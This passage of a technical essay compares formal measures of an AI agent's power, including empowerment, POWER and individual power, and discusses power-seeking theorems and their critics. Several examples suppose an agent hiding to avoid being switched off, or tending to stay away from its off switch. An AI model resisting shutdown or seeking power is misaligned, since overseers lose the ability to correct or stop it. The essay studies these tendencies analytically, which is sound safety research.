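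| Deliver the parcel while gaining as little access as possible | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The last two baselines differ for the locked room because a guard will open any door on request, which takes two moves longer than fetching the key. The quickest delivery includes taking the key, so taking it is no gain against that baseline, but it adds 3 bits of empowerment compared with asking the guard and saves only two moves.

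Neither baseline is obviously right. If the baseline is the quickest policy, any gain in power that saves even a moment doesn't count as power-seeking, and on a hard task that could exclude a great deal. Ordinary convenience counts as power-seeking if the baseline is the policy with the least access. Azarm and colleagues rely on a baseline of this kind when they define power-seeking as taking more than the task requires, and "requires" could mean either. To check that their benchmark registers power-seeking when it is present, they gave models prompts that explicitly called for it, and they detected it every time.

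The score also depends on when it is measured. A robot that returns the key before the tenth move scores 0 compared with waiting, even though it could enter any room while it held the key. Averaging over all ten moves would count that period. The horizon has a larger effect. With a horizon of four moves, a robot in the hall without the key could fetch it, return and enter any locked room, so its empowerment is 5 bits with or without the key, and taking the key scores 0.

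### Baselines in a changing world

Subtracting a baseline matters most when the agent's power would change anyway. If a caretaker unlocks every room at noon, a robot that has done nothing gains 3 bits of empowerment, but its score against a baseline of waiting is correctly 0. If someone is coming to switch the robot off, waiting leaves it with 0 bits. A robot that hides until the person leaves and then returns to the hall has the same 2 bits it started with, but its score is 2. Without the baseline, a measure of rising empowerment would miss resistance to being switched off, which is one of the main things people worry about.

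Research on side effects has run into the same problem. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted to penalise an agent for disrupting its surroundings more than necessary, and compared three baselines in small gridworlds.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In the sushi restaurant example, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, the agent instead has a reason to undo what it has achieved. For example, it earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase reaches the end and breaks, then puts the vase back because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The third baseline is, at each step, what would have happened if the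 agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. This baseline avoids both problems.

A seeking score would have similar faults if developers used it as a penalty in training. A robot whose job is to replace its own worn-out battery would have a reason to put the old one back afterwards, because it would still have the old one if it had waited. The stepwise baseline removes that reason but can miss delayed gains. If the robot writes to the locksmith for a key that arrives a week later, the letter changes nothing on the next step, and by the time the key arrives, the letter is part of the past that the robot and the baseline share. Krakovna and colleagues deal with delays by running forward both the branch where the agent acts and the branch where it doesn't, with the agent doing nothing further in either, and comparing what happens. This comparison would include the key's arrival.

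Their own measure of disruption, relative reachability, would not detect it. It averages how much harder each possible state has become to reach and ignores any state that has become easier. That suits a measure of damage, but an agent that only gains access gets no penalty.

They also distinguish effects that a task needs from effects that the agent could avoid. An agent can cross a room without breaking the vase in its way, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. They weigh the penalty against the reward, so that breaking the vase is not worth the little time it saves, but breaking the eggs is worth it for the omelette. This can lead an agent to behave well, but an observer cannot use it to work out why an agent took a key.

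### Why the robot took the key

The ideal baseline would be the same robot without any interest in power. Nobody can observe that robot, but one can change the situation so that the actual robot would get a particular benefit without acting. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) bases its definition of intention on this idea. An agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would not light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

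The definition of intention covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to resist being switched off before it has finished, because it would skip either step if the result were guaranteed. Likewise, a robot that must enter locked room 7 to deliver a parcel intends to get the key, but not to get access to the other 27 locked rooms, since that would not help it deliver the parcel.

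This suggests two experiments, each of which provides one of the benefits in another way.

| Change to the building | Robot that only needs room 7 | Robot that wants wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody leaves room 7 open | Leaves the key | Takes the key |
| Another 28 rooms become open to it, but room 7 stays locked | Takes the key | Leaves the key |

In the last row, the second robot leaves the key only if it is satisfied with 28 extra rooms. If it always wants more, it will take the key in both cases. A robot with both motives will also take the key in both cases, because it would leave it only if it got both benefits in another way. Ward and colleagues allow for such combined motives. In their example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and no single reason would be enough. They require the smallest set of outcomes that together would make the alternative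 just as good, which excludes the newsletter she also receives from the charity.

The experiments have to change what the robot believes as well as the building. A robot that doesn't know room 7 is open will still fetch the key for the same innocent reason as before. The robot's beliefs also matter for the seeking score. If it goes out of its way to pick up a worthless piece of metal that it mistakes for the master key, its score is 0 bits using the true probabilities and 3 bits using its own beliefs. The second score is a better guide to what the robot was seeking.

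Inferring intention from behaviour also requires assumptions about the agent. Ward and colleagues prove that their behavioural definition of intention matches the one based on the agent's beliefs and utility if the agent is robustly optimal and changes its behaviour only when it gains from the change. A robot that doesn't meet these conditions might ignore the open door simply because it is inattentive. Their formal treatment covers only a single decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy.

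### Varying the goals

Another approach is to give the robot many errands and see whether it takes the key on all of them. Suppose one robot takes the key only when the parcel is for a locked room, and another takes it every time. If each of the 31 rooms is equally likely to be the destination, their average scores against waiting are 2.71 and 3 bits, which are hard to tell apart. Against the quickest delivery, they are 0 and 0.29 bits. The second robot's average is low only because just three of the rooms are open. On each errand to an open room, it gains 3 bits that it did not need, so it is better to report those errands separately.

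Turner and colleagues count an action as seeking power if it leads to states with more power. Their definition does not distinguish between these robots on the errands to locked rooms. We can tell them apart by varying their goals, which shows whether the gain in power depends on the task.

Effective empowerment is misleading here. The first robot's choice to take the key reveals something about its errand and carries about 0.46 bits, while the second robot takes the key whatever its errand, so its choice carries 0 bits. The general reason, given by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, is that if a hundred goals lead to only two observable behaviours, watching the agent can reveal at most one bit about its goal. According to the instrumental convergence argument, agents with very different goals will acquire the same things. The more closely an agent fits this prediction, the less its acquisitions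 add to any measure of how its behaviour varies with its goals.

Several explanations remain for why the robot takes the key on every errand. Since 28 of the 31 rooms need the key, training on such errands could have produced a habit. One could test this by changing the locks to ones that open with an access card and leaving a card beside the old key. The robot should take the card if it wants access, and the old key if it is acting from habit. Alternatively, the robot may be planning ahead, because the next parcel will probably be for a locked room. That is power-seeking of the kind the instrumental convergence argument describes, but it should stop if the robot believes this is its last delivery.

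Changing the errands also doesn't change the robot's own goals. A robot that has its own reason to get into room 7 will fetch the key on every errand, and so will a robot that wants access to the whole building. Sending the robot on more errands won't distinguish these two cases, but leaving room 7 open might, because a robot that only wants to get into room 7 would no longer need the key.

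## Power as average optimal value

Varying a robot's goals helps to show why it took a key. Averaging over goals also gives a way to measure power without counting bits. Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they score a state by how well an agent could do from there, on average, if its goal were drawn at random. They call the score POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

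V*_R(s, γ) is the optimal value of s under the reward function R, meaning the largest discounted total of points the agent could expect from s onwards. E_R is the average over a distribution of reward functions, which somebody has to choose. Subtracting R(s) removes the starting state's points, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front turns the total into a weighted average of points per step. Without it, the score would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

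Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws is n/(n + 1) on average. A robot on its off switch collects the reward of a single state forever, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, and one that can settle in any of eight has 8/9. The corresponding empowerment values are 0, 1 and 3 bits. Each doubling of the options adds one bit of empowerment but adds less and less to POWER, which can't exceed 1.

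The robot on nine cells has these values of POWER:

| Starting cell | γ close to 0 | γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corner | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Middle of a side | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| Centre | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| Off switch | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An impatient agent cares only about the next step, so the first column ranks the cells in the same order as one-step empowerment. A patient agent can walk to the best of the nine cells and stay there, so its starting cell hardly matters unless it starts at the off switch. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can reliably move from either of two states to the other in one step, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. POWER therefore stops distinguishing states at high γ, much as empowerment does at long horizons.

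### Two reliable doors or eight unreliable ones

Suppose an agent can push one door and then must stay wherever it ends up. One corridor has two doors that always open. Another has eight doors that each open with probability 0.4, and if the chosen door stays shut, the agent ends up in the same cell whichever door it tried.

| | Two doors, always open | Eight doors, open 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
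| Empowerment | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | 0.4 × log₂ 8 = 1.2 bits |
| POWER | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 0.4 × 8/9 + 0.6 × 1/2 ≈ 0.656 |

The eight doors have higher empowerment but lower POWER than the two doors. Feedback doesn't explain this difference. The agent acts only once and learns nothing beforehand, so open-loop and closed-loop empowerment are the same.

Empowerment and POWER can rank the same doors differently because they give different weight to variety and reliability. Eight doors have more empowerment than the two reliable ones if they open more than a third of the time, but they have more POWER only if they open more than three sevenths of the time. If doors open less than a third of the time, no number of them can match the POWER of two reliable ones. For example, 2,048 doors that open one time in ten have 1.1 bits of empowerment, more than the two reliable doors, but their POWER is only 0.55.

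If agents with these random rewards could choose a corridor, about 54% of them would take the two reliable doors. But the result depends on the distribution of rewards. If each place is instead worth 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, the eight doors have a POWER of about 0.037 and the two doors about 0.020, because an agent that values almost nothing benefits from having more rooms to choose from.

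### Turner's counterexamples to empowerment

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) objects that empowerment needs an arbitrary horizon and ignores the agent's discount rate. His first counterexample is a state whose empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows.

A simple world of this kind has a hall with two rooms off it. The agent must enter one of the rooms on every odd step and return to the hall on every even step. Starting from the hall, its empowerment to the final state is 1 bit at odd horizons and 0 bits at even ones. Feedback makes no difference because each action has a predictable result.

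Using the whole trajectory as the target stops the alternation, but the agent makes a new choice every other step, so the total grows without limit. Turner instead suggests measuring the capacity from the choice of a stationary policy to the trajectory. If such a policy always takes the same action in the same state, the agent enters the same room every time, so only two trajectories are possible and the capacity is 1 bit at every horizon. In any other finite world, the value also converges as the horizon grows, because a longer trajectory never makes the policies harder to tell apart and there are finitely many policies.

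In his other two examples, the agent passes through a black state on its way to a red one. The choice of black state determines the red state in the first world, while the agent can choose the two independently in the second. With two states of each colour, empowerment to the final state is 1 bit in both worlds, after either one step or two. But only the second world always lets the agent have both the black state and the red state it likes best.

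Counting trajectories does distinguish this pair, since the first world has two (1 bit) and the second has four (2 bits). If the agent stays in the red state for good, POWER at γ = 0.5 is about 0.617 in the first world and 0.667 in the second. The gap disappears as γ approaches 1, because a state that the agent passes through only once then carries almost no weight.

Ji and colleagues' version of policy-choice empowerment, which uses a single observation of the agent at a random time, fixes only the first problem. It gives γ/(1 + γ) bits in the hall, or 0.47 bits at γ = 0.9. It gives γ bits in both coloured worlds, because it uses only that one observation.

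| Measure | Settles as the horizon grows | Distinguishes the coloured worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Final state, with or without feedback | No | No |
| State at a random time | Yes (no fixed horizon) | No |
| Whole trajectory, any policy | No (grows without limit) | Yes |
| Whole trajectory, stationary policies | Yes | Yes |
| POWER | Yes (no fixed horizon) | Yes |

So Turner's objections apply to empowerment to the final state, and his own repair resolves them. He still prefers POWER for Markov decision processes because it is based on optimal value. The repair makes no difference to the two corridors of doors, where the agent acts only once. Like other trajectory measures, the repaired measure also wrongly credits an agent with any action that somebody could later deduce from the record.

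### POWER and the four tests

An agent whose actions do nothing has a POWER of 0.5 under independent uniform rewards, since it still collects the reward of whatever state it is in. Subtracting this 0.5 makes POWER pass the null test. Unlike process empowerment, POWER doesn't count the persisting coin as control. But if the distribution gives some states higher rewards than others, an agent locked in a high-reward room can have more POWER than one free to roam among low-reward states.

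POWER passes the feedback test because optimal policies respond to the current state. In the example of the lamp switch whose wiring depends on a coin toss, if rewards depend only on whether the lamp ends up on or off, an agent that sees the indicator light has a POWER of 2/3 when γ is close to 1, compared with 1/2 for a blind agent. However, Turner and colleagues' definition assumes that the agent always sees the full state, so it cannot be used to measure what an agent gains by acquiring information.

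With independent rewards for every state, POWER fails the relevance test. Twenty lamps in a locked cupboard have more than a million arrangements, each with its own reward, so controlling them gives a POWER of almost 1, compared with 2/3 for controlling the bolt on the building's only door. A distribution in which rewards hardly depend on the lamps would correct this, but somebody would have to decide that the lamps don't matter. As with empowerment, adding a record of every past action to the state makes POWER the same everywhere, if each possible record has its own reward.

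POWER does no better than empowerment on the motive test, because it too is a property of a state. Turner and colleagues' formal definition of seeking more POWER doesn't help, since it only requires that one action lead, on average, to states with at least as much POWER as those another action leads to.

### What the theorems prove

Almost any state can have the highest POWER under a suitable distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues point out that this is true even of the off switch, if the agent is certain to want only that. Their theorems therefore concern what is true for most reward functions, in a special sense of "most". The values of any reward function can be shuffled among the states to produce other reward functions. One option beats another for most reward functions if, whichever function one starts with, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first option as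 favour the second.

For example, suppose an agent has to enter one of two rooms and can never come back. Each room has two places. The agent can settle in either place in the right-hand room, but in only one in the left-hand room, because it has to leave the other after a single step. If a reward function makes the left-hand room better, swapping the rewards between matching places in the two rooms makes the right-hand room better, since the agent can do there whatever it could have done on the left. Each reward function that favors the left is therefore matched by one that favors the right. At γ = 0.9 and with uniformly distributed rewards, an agent in a place where it can settle has a POWER of 0.59 on the left and 0.67 on the right.

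Turner and colleagues prove three main results of this kind.

1. If the options from one state include a relabelled copy of the options from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions.
2. If one action leads to options that include a copy of what another action leads to, then for most reward functions it is at least as likely to be optimal. This requires that the agent cannot reach either set of options by some other action.
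3. An agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future tends to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes.

The last result is the easiest to apply, because the routes to the outcomes don't have to match. It implies that such agents tend to avoid being shut down if shutdown is one final state among many. For the nine-cell robot, if all nine rewards are different, the off switch has the highest reward in one ninth of the shuffles, so a patient robot stays away from it in the other eight ninths. The result is about where an agent ends up, so it doesn't show that the agent will avoid passing through a given state.

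The definition of POWER does not guarantee that seeking it is optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent that goes north can still reach three final states, while one that goes north-east can reach only two of those three. POWER is 3/4 at the state to the north and 2/3 at the state to the north-east. Yet going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3, because going north is a detour unless the agent wants the one final state it can't reach by going north-east.

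The theorems assume a finite, fully observed world and an agent that behaves optimally. The assumption of optimal behavior can give odd results, because some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet we wouldn't normally say that a person who buys a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define another version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. Suppose one state offers two outcomes that are easy to find, while another offers three, two of which each require guessing one action out of an astronomical number. Ordinary POWER is 2/3 for the first state and 3/4 for the second. If the agent hasn't found the two rare actions, the second state's POWER is only 1/2 under the new version.

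In his thesis, Turner extends the theorems from optimal decision-makers to "retargetable" ones, meaning those that can be directed towards different outcomes by changing a parameter. He argues that useful AI training processes often have this property. He also shows that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking.

### Do all patient agents want empowerment?

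Some AI alignment researchers draw a bolder conclusion, which is that agents with long horizons converge on empowerment itself. Their argument has four premises.

1. An agent's preferences about the future amount to a discounted sum of rewards over time.
2. As γ approaches 1, almost all of that sum lies in the distant future, so what the agent gets in the short term hardly matters.
3. Whatever an agent wants in the distant future, the best preparation is to gain control first, so agents with very different goals start with similar plans.
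4. Empowerment measures the kind of control that they would all try to gain.

If this is right, empowerment can stand in for the long-term part of almost any goal. An AI system could then help people by empowering them, without first learning their values in detail. A selfish system and a helpful one would also look alike for a long time, which would make the motive test even harder.

The first premise leaves out agents that care how they achieve something. A person who won't break a promise to gain an advantage is not just adding up rewards from future states, unless those states include a record of what she did. The second premise doesn't fit people well, since they care about the near future. Supporters of the argument accept this and propose learning people's short-term wants separately. A pure maximiser of long-term empowerment would save its resources and never spend them.

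The third premise is plausible while an agent is gathering things that serve many purposes, such as money. It is less plausible when a choice permanently rules out some outcomes. In the nine-cell example, a patient robot will avoid the off switch for eight ninths of the shuffled reward functions, but it will then go to one of eight different cells, depending on the reward function.

The corridors of doors are a counterexample to the fourth premise. Among agents with uniform random rewards, 54% choose the corridor with less empowerment, and this share is the same at every discount rate because an agent stays forever in the place it reaches. Supporters could reply that such cases are unusual, because money or computing power tends to make outcomes both more varied and more reliable. That may be true, but it is a claim about the world and doesn't follow from having a long horizon.

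Critics also object that capacity can be useless to whoever has it. If an AI system sat a woman down at a machine that encrypts her key presses and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe, her empowerment would be enormous, but she would have no idea which keys to press. Ordinary POWER would also overrate her position, because an optimal policy already takes the code into account. The version based on policies she knows would be low.

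### From theorems to real behaviour

Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that results of this kind give little support to the prediction that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. One of his objections is that the theorems show only that many goals favour keeping options open or avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad adds that, under their notion of power, an agent that values shutdown most could seek power by shutting itself down.

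He also questions what the count of shuffled reward functions is supposed to predict. The other ways an agent's rewards might have been arranged don't affect its behavior once its goal is fixed. The count matters only if designers could easily have produced something like a shuffled version by mistake, and this needs an argument because designers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems describe what to expect of an arbitrary reward function, while designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

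Thorstad's most original example replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Only harmless activity, such as counting sheep, happens there. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. With 100 states in Dreamland and four places to settle elsewhere, a patient agent with independent uniform rewards would choose Dreamland 96% of the time.

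A defender of the theorems can accept this result, but then a designer could prevent resistance to shutdown by offering agents a sufficiently large Dreamland. Alternatively, the defender can say that a sensible agent would see little difference between the sheep-counting states in Dreamland. This seems the better answer, but it means that we can't just count states. We also have to know which differences between states the agent cares about, and from that we might learn that it doesn't mind being shut down.

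Thorstad raises two further objections to the kind of agent in the models. He thinks it odd to model a system clever enough to overpower humanity as having a simple scheme of rewards attached to states. He also thinks the models leave out moral understanding and motivation. For example, someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the true moral values among these actions would favour something other than helping, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her.

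Tarsney partly replies to this. He agrees that the earlier theorems assume too much about agents' goals and surroundings, and he replaces rewards at each step with any utility function over final outcomes. He still assumes that agents maximise expected utility. An agent might dislike power for its own sake, but someone who knows nothing about its goals has no more reason to expect that than to expect it to like power. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

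Thorstad and Tarsney partly ask different questions. Thorstad asks what is likely to happen given the choices designers will make, while Tarsney asks what follows if we know almost nothing about an agent's goals, and leaves open whether this will be true of real systems. The theorems are therefore more useful for identifying where a designer's choices matter than for predicting what a particular trained system will do.

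### Comparing options without a number

Tarsney compares the sets of lotteries that an agent could bring about from each position, rather than assigning each position a score. A lottery gives a probability to each final outcome. He then asks which position an agent would choose if its utility function were drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no range of utilities and almost never gives every outcome the same value. He defines four senses in which position A can offer more power than position B.

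| Sense of power | What A offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery that B offers, and more | More likely to choose A |
| Interiority | Every lottery that B offers, with room to improve on it in every direction | Almost certain to choose A |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of B's lotteries, and more | At least as likely to choose A as B |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of B's lotteries, with room around it in every direction | More likely to choose A |

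Survival counts as a gain in power under inclusion, assuming a living agent could get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. Resources that help with every goal count as a gain under interiority, and an agent will take at least a small risk to gain power in that sense. But both senses require A to offer everything that B does.

The permuted senses allow for trade-offs, but permuted inclusion has weaker consequences. In Tarsney's example, option B gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Option A offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns B's lottery into the first of A's, so A has more power in this sense. But every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses B, and every agent that prefers 2 to 1 would choose A even without its second lottery, so the second lottery doesn't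 lead any more agents to choose A.

None of the four senses ranks the corridor with eight doors against the corridor with two, because the first offers more choices but never guarantees an outcome. POWER does rank them, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of rewards, and a different distribution can reverse the order.

Tarsney compares two kinds of power over n outcomes to prove that no ranking by power settles every choice. The first lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the rest equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 3/(n + 2), while every other outcome has a probability of 1/(n + 2). With ten outcomes, an agent that dislikes only one of them gets an expected utility of 1 from the first kind of power and 11/12 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. Either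 goal is possible when nothing is known about which outcomes an agent prefers, so the choice between the two kinds of power depends on which kind of goal is more common.

The difficulty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Every expected utility maximiser likes absolute power at least as much as any other position, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. If a future AI system has a good chance of gaining that much control, the argument from instrumental convergence may therefore predict its behaviour fairly well, unless the system already expects to do well without the control or the attempt would require giving up too much. In a world of many rivals, where even the strongest cannot hope for anything close to absolute power, the argument may have very little predictive value.

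## Influence and the ability to attain goals

An agent with many bits of empowerment can bring about many distinguishable futures, but it may not want any of them. POWER takes wants into account by averaging over reward functions. Heitzig and Potham define a measure closer to the everyday meaning of power in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their measure, individual power, is roughly the number of goals on a list that a person could attain. They designed it to measure people's power because they want AI systems to protect that power.

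### Counting attainable goals

A goal here is a set of states, such as all the states in which a woman is in room 7. Her capability for a goal g, written C(s, g), is the discounted probability that she would reach it from state s if she pursued it. It is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if she has no chance of reaching it. The calculation uses a model of how she behaves when she pursues each goal, which can include habits and mistakes. Individual power is then

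individual power = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over every goal g on the list

The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms:

- The names of the goals don't matter, a better chance of any goal increases power, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. A goal that is equally attainable in two states doesn't affect which of them ranks higher. These axioms require a sum over goals.
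- Shifting some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, and delaying all goals equally leaves the ranking of states unchanged. These axioms require each term to be C raised to a power greater than 1.
- If someone is in two unconnected situations at once, her power is the sum of her power in each. This requires the logarithm.

Their axioms for capability itself are less restrictive, and they chose the discounted probability because it is the simplest form that satisfies these axioms. They suggest setting ζ to 2. Someone who can choose freely among k goals then has log₂ k bits, and someone who faces k equally likely outcomes that she can't influence has −log₂ k bits.

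The two corridors of doors show the effect of ζ. Suppose each room is a goal, as is the cell behind the unreliable doors, and there is no discounting.

| | Two doors, always open | Eight doors, open 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1.2 bits |
| Individual power, ζ = 1 | 1 bit | 1.93 bits |
| Individual power, ζ = 2 | 1 bit | 0.71 bits |

When ζ is 2, individual power ranks the reliable doors higher, as POWER did with uniform rewards. When ζ is 1, it favours the eight doors more strongly than empowerment does.

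Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as empowerment for a single choice in which ζ is 1, every outcome is a goal and the person always picks the best action for her goal. Let Z be the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability under the action that makes it most likely. Individual power is then log₂ Z. Dividing the same probabilities by Z gives a reference distribution, and each action's outcomes depart from it by at most log₂ Z bits on average. Mutual information is at most the average departure from any fixed reference, so empowerment can't exceed log₂ Z.

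This inequality can fail when people make mistakes, because empowerment doesn't account for them. Suppose a woman picks the option she wants from a menu about 20 times as often as any other single option. With ζ at 2, her individual power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options and falls to 1.5 bits with 100. Her empowerment rises from 4.2 bits to 6.6 over the same range, even though with 100 options she gets what she wants only 17% of the time.

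### From attainment to influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through goal revelation, their name for I(G; ξ), the information that a trajectory gives about the goal behind it. Their theorem of November 2026 states that

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ closed-loop empowerment

This section uses Capdepuy's version of empowerment, with the whole trajectory as the target variable. The person has one of N equally likely goals and keeps it throughout, and no trajectory satisfies two goals. One way to guarantee this is to count only the first target the person reaches, so someone whose goal is room 3 fails if they go through room 2 to get there.

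The floor comes from an argument about guessing.

1. An observer watches the trajectory and guesses that the person was pursuing whichever goal she attained.
2. This guess is right at least as often as she succeeds, so its average success rate is at least her average capability.
3. Raising capabilities to the power ζ can only lower them, so that average is at least 2^(individual power) / N. The observer is therefore wrong with a probability of at most e = 1 − 2^(individual power) / N.
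4. Fano's inequality limits the uncertainty that remains after the guess. It takes at most h(e) bits to establish whether the guess was right and, in the fraction e of cases where it was wrong, at most log₂(N − 1) bits to identify the true goal.
5. The observer started with log₂ N bits of uncertainty, so the trajectory revealed at least log₂ N − h(e) − e·log₂(N − 1).

If e is no better than the error rate of a random guess, the floor is zero.

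The next inequality holds because a goal can affect the trajectory only through the person's actions. Feedback invalidates the usual argument that information can't increase as it passes through the actions. Suppose a coin falls, and a woman nods if it shows the side she wanted. Knowing her goal alone doesn't help anyone predict the coin, but someone who knows her goal and sees her nod can work out how it fell. Massey's converse, a theorem about channels with feedback, avoids this problem by going one step at a time. Given the earlier states and the actions so far, knowing the goal doesn't improve a prediction of the next state. Summed over all steps, the goal and the actions together therefore carry no more information than the actions alone, so the goal by itself can't carry more than the actions do.

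The last inequality holds because closed-loop empowerment is the maximum directed information over a set of policies, and the woman's behaviour, averaged over her possible goals, is one of those policies.

The theorem puts only the floor below empowerment. Putting individual power itself below empowerment would contradict Heitzig and Potham's result for single choices. The floor can be lower than individual power. If someone can attain each of two goals 90% of the time and ζ is 1, their individual power is log₂ 1.8 ≈ 0.85 bits, but the floor is 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits.

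### Seven toggles and four doors

High empowerment does not guarantee that a given goal is attainable. In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person wants to enter one of four rooms within three steps. A robot chooses whether the doors or a board of seven toggles will respond to her. If the board responds, she cannot enter a room, but she can flip one toggle or none at each step, which gives her 8³ = 512 possible trajectories. If the doors respond, she can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or enter none, which gives her 13 trajectories.

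| | Toggles respond | Doors respond |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop empowerment, whole trajectory | log₂ 512 = 9 bits | log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment, final state only | log₂ 64 = 6 bits | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Probability of attaining her goal | 0 | 1 |

A robot that maximised her empowerment would choose the board and leave her in the hall. It would make the same choice with or without feedback, because every action has a predictable result, and also if only the final state counted. POWER with an independent reward for every state would be higher for the board too. The board's margin grows without limit as the number of toggles or steps increases, but a person with four possible goals can never use more than 2 bits of it to pursue them.

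She could use the board to signal which room she wants. That would raise goal revelation to as much as 2 bits, but every door would still be shut.

### A scrambled interface

Revelation can also be high when attainment is zero. Suppose an interface produces whichever of two goals a person aims for 90% of the time, and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. As with the corridor of doors, revelation is 0.9 × log₂ 2 = 0.9 bits. If somebody swaps the wiring so that pursuing either goal produces the other, revelation is still 0.9 bits because the outcomes identify the goal equally well. But the person never gets what she wants, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

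This result assumes that she keeps behaving as before. If she noticed the swap, she could aim for the goal she didn't want and succeed 90% of the time, just as an agent can use a lamp switch that always does the opposite. The example is therefore most relevant to people who don't understand a machine or can't experiment with it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention an earlier observation by Reddy, Levine and Dragan that randomly rearranging the keys of an assistive interface doesn't change how much information the user's commands carry about the next state.

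They also derive a floor that developers could compute from records of a deployed system, and it works even if goals overlap. It needs only the rate P at which users attain the goal they pursue and the average number K of goals that a trajectory satisfies, whether or not the user intended them:

goal revelation ≥ P·log₂[P / (K/N)] + (1 − P)·log₂[(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)]

With four goals and a success rate of 90%, the floor is 1.37 bits if each trajectory satisfies one goal on average, and 0.53 bits if it satisfies two. The floor has been proposed as a way to monitor the power users retain, but not as a training objective, because rewarding a system on its own measurement would corrupt the measurement. However, the floor would still be 0.42 bits if users always got one of the three goals they weren't pursuing. The success rate, which is needed to calculate the floor anyway, seems better to monitor.

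### Random environments

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how often the measures disagree in environments that were not designed to separate them. They simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person chooses once among eight actions, each of which can lead to any of five outcomes with randomly generated probabilities. Every outcome is a goal, and she always picks the action most likely to produce the one she wants.

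The inequalities held in every state. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Mean individual power, with ζ at 1, was 1.228 bits, more than twice the mean empowerment. Most of the 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal remained after the outcome was known. Noise accounted for 1.687 bits of what remained, and another 0.138 bits remained because different goals sometimes have the same best action, which happened in a third of the states.

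The measures ranked states similarly but not identically. The mean rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.751 between empowerment and revelation, 0.619 between revelation and the floor, and 0.581 between empowerment and the floor. A correlation of 0.581 means that empowerment and the floor put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order on average. Because the floor always rises with individual power in this simulation, 0.581 is also the mean correlation between empowerment and individual power.

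Empowerment and revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor in 41.8%. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, but that understates the agreement, because two states picked at random from 50 would match only 2% of the time. Even when the top states differed, they were often close in rank. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for revelation.

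So empowerment is a fair guide to attainment in these environments, but the environments favour agreement between the two. Every outcome is relevant to the person's goals, unlike the toggles, and nobody has scrambled the interface. The correlation between empowerment and revelation also fell as the environments grew, from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The simulation also sets ζ to 1, which Heitzig and Potham's reliability axiom rules out. At that setting the measure gives no extra weight to reliability, so the results may not hold for the version they recommend.

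### An AI system's own power

The agent in the mathematics need not be human. The toggle board, the scrambled interface and the floor under revelation all still apply if an AI system replaces the person and everyone else becomes part of the environment. A high empowerment score is therefore weak evidence that an AI system could attain any particular goal.

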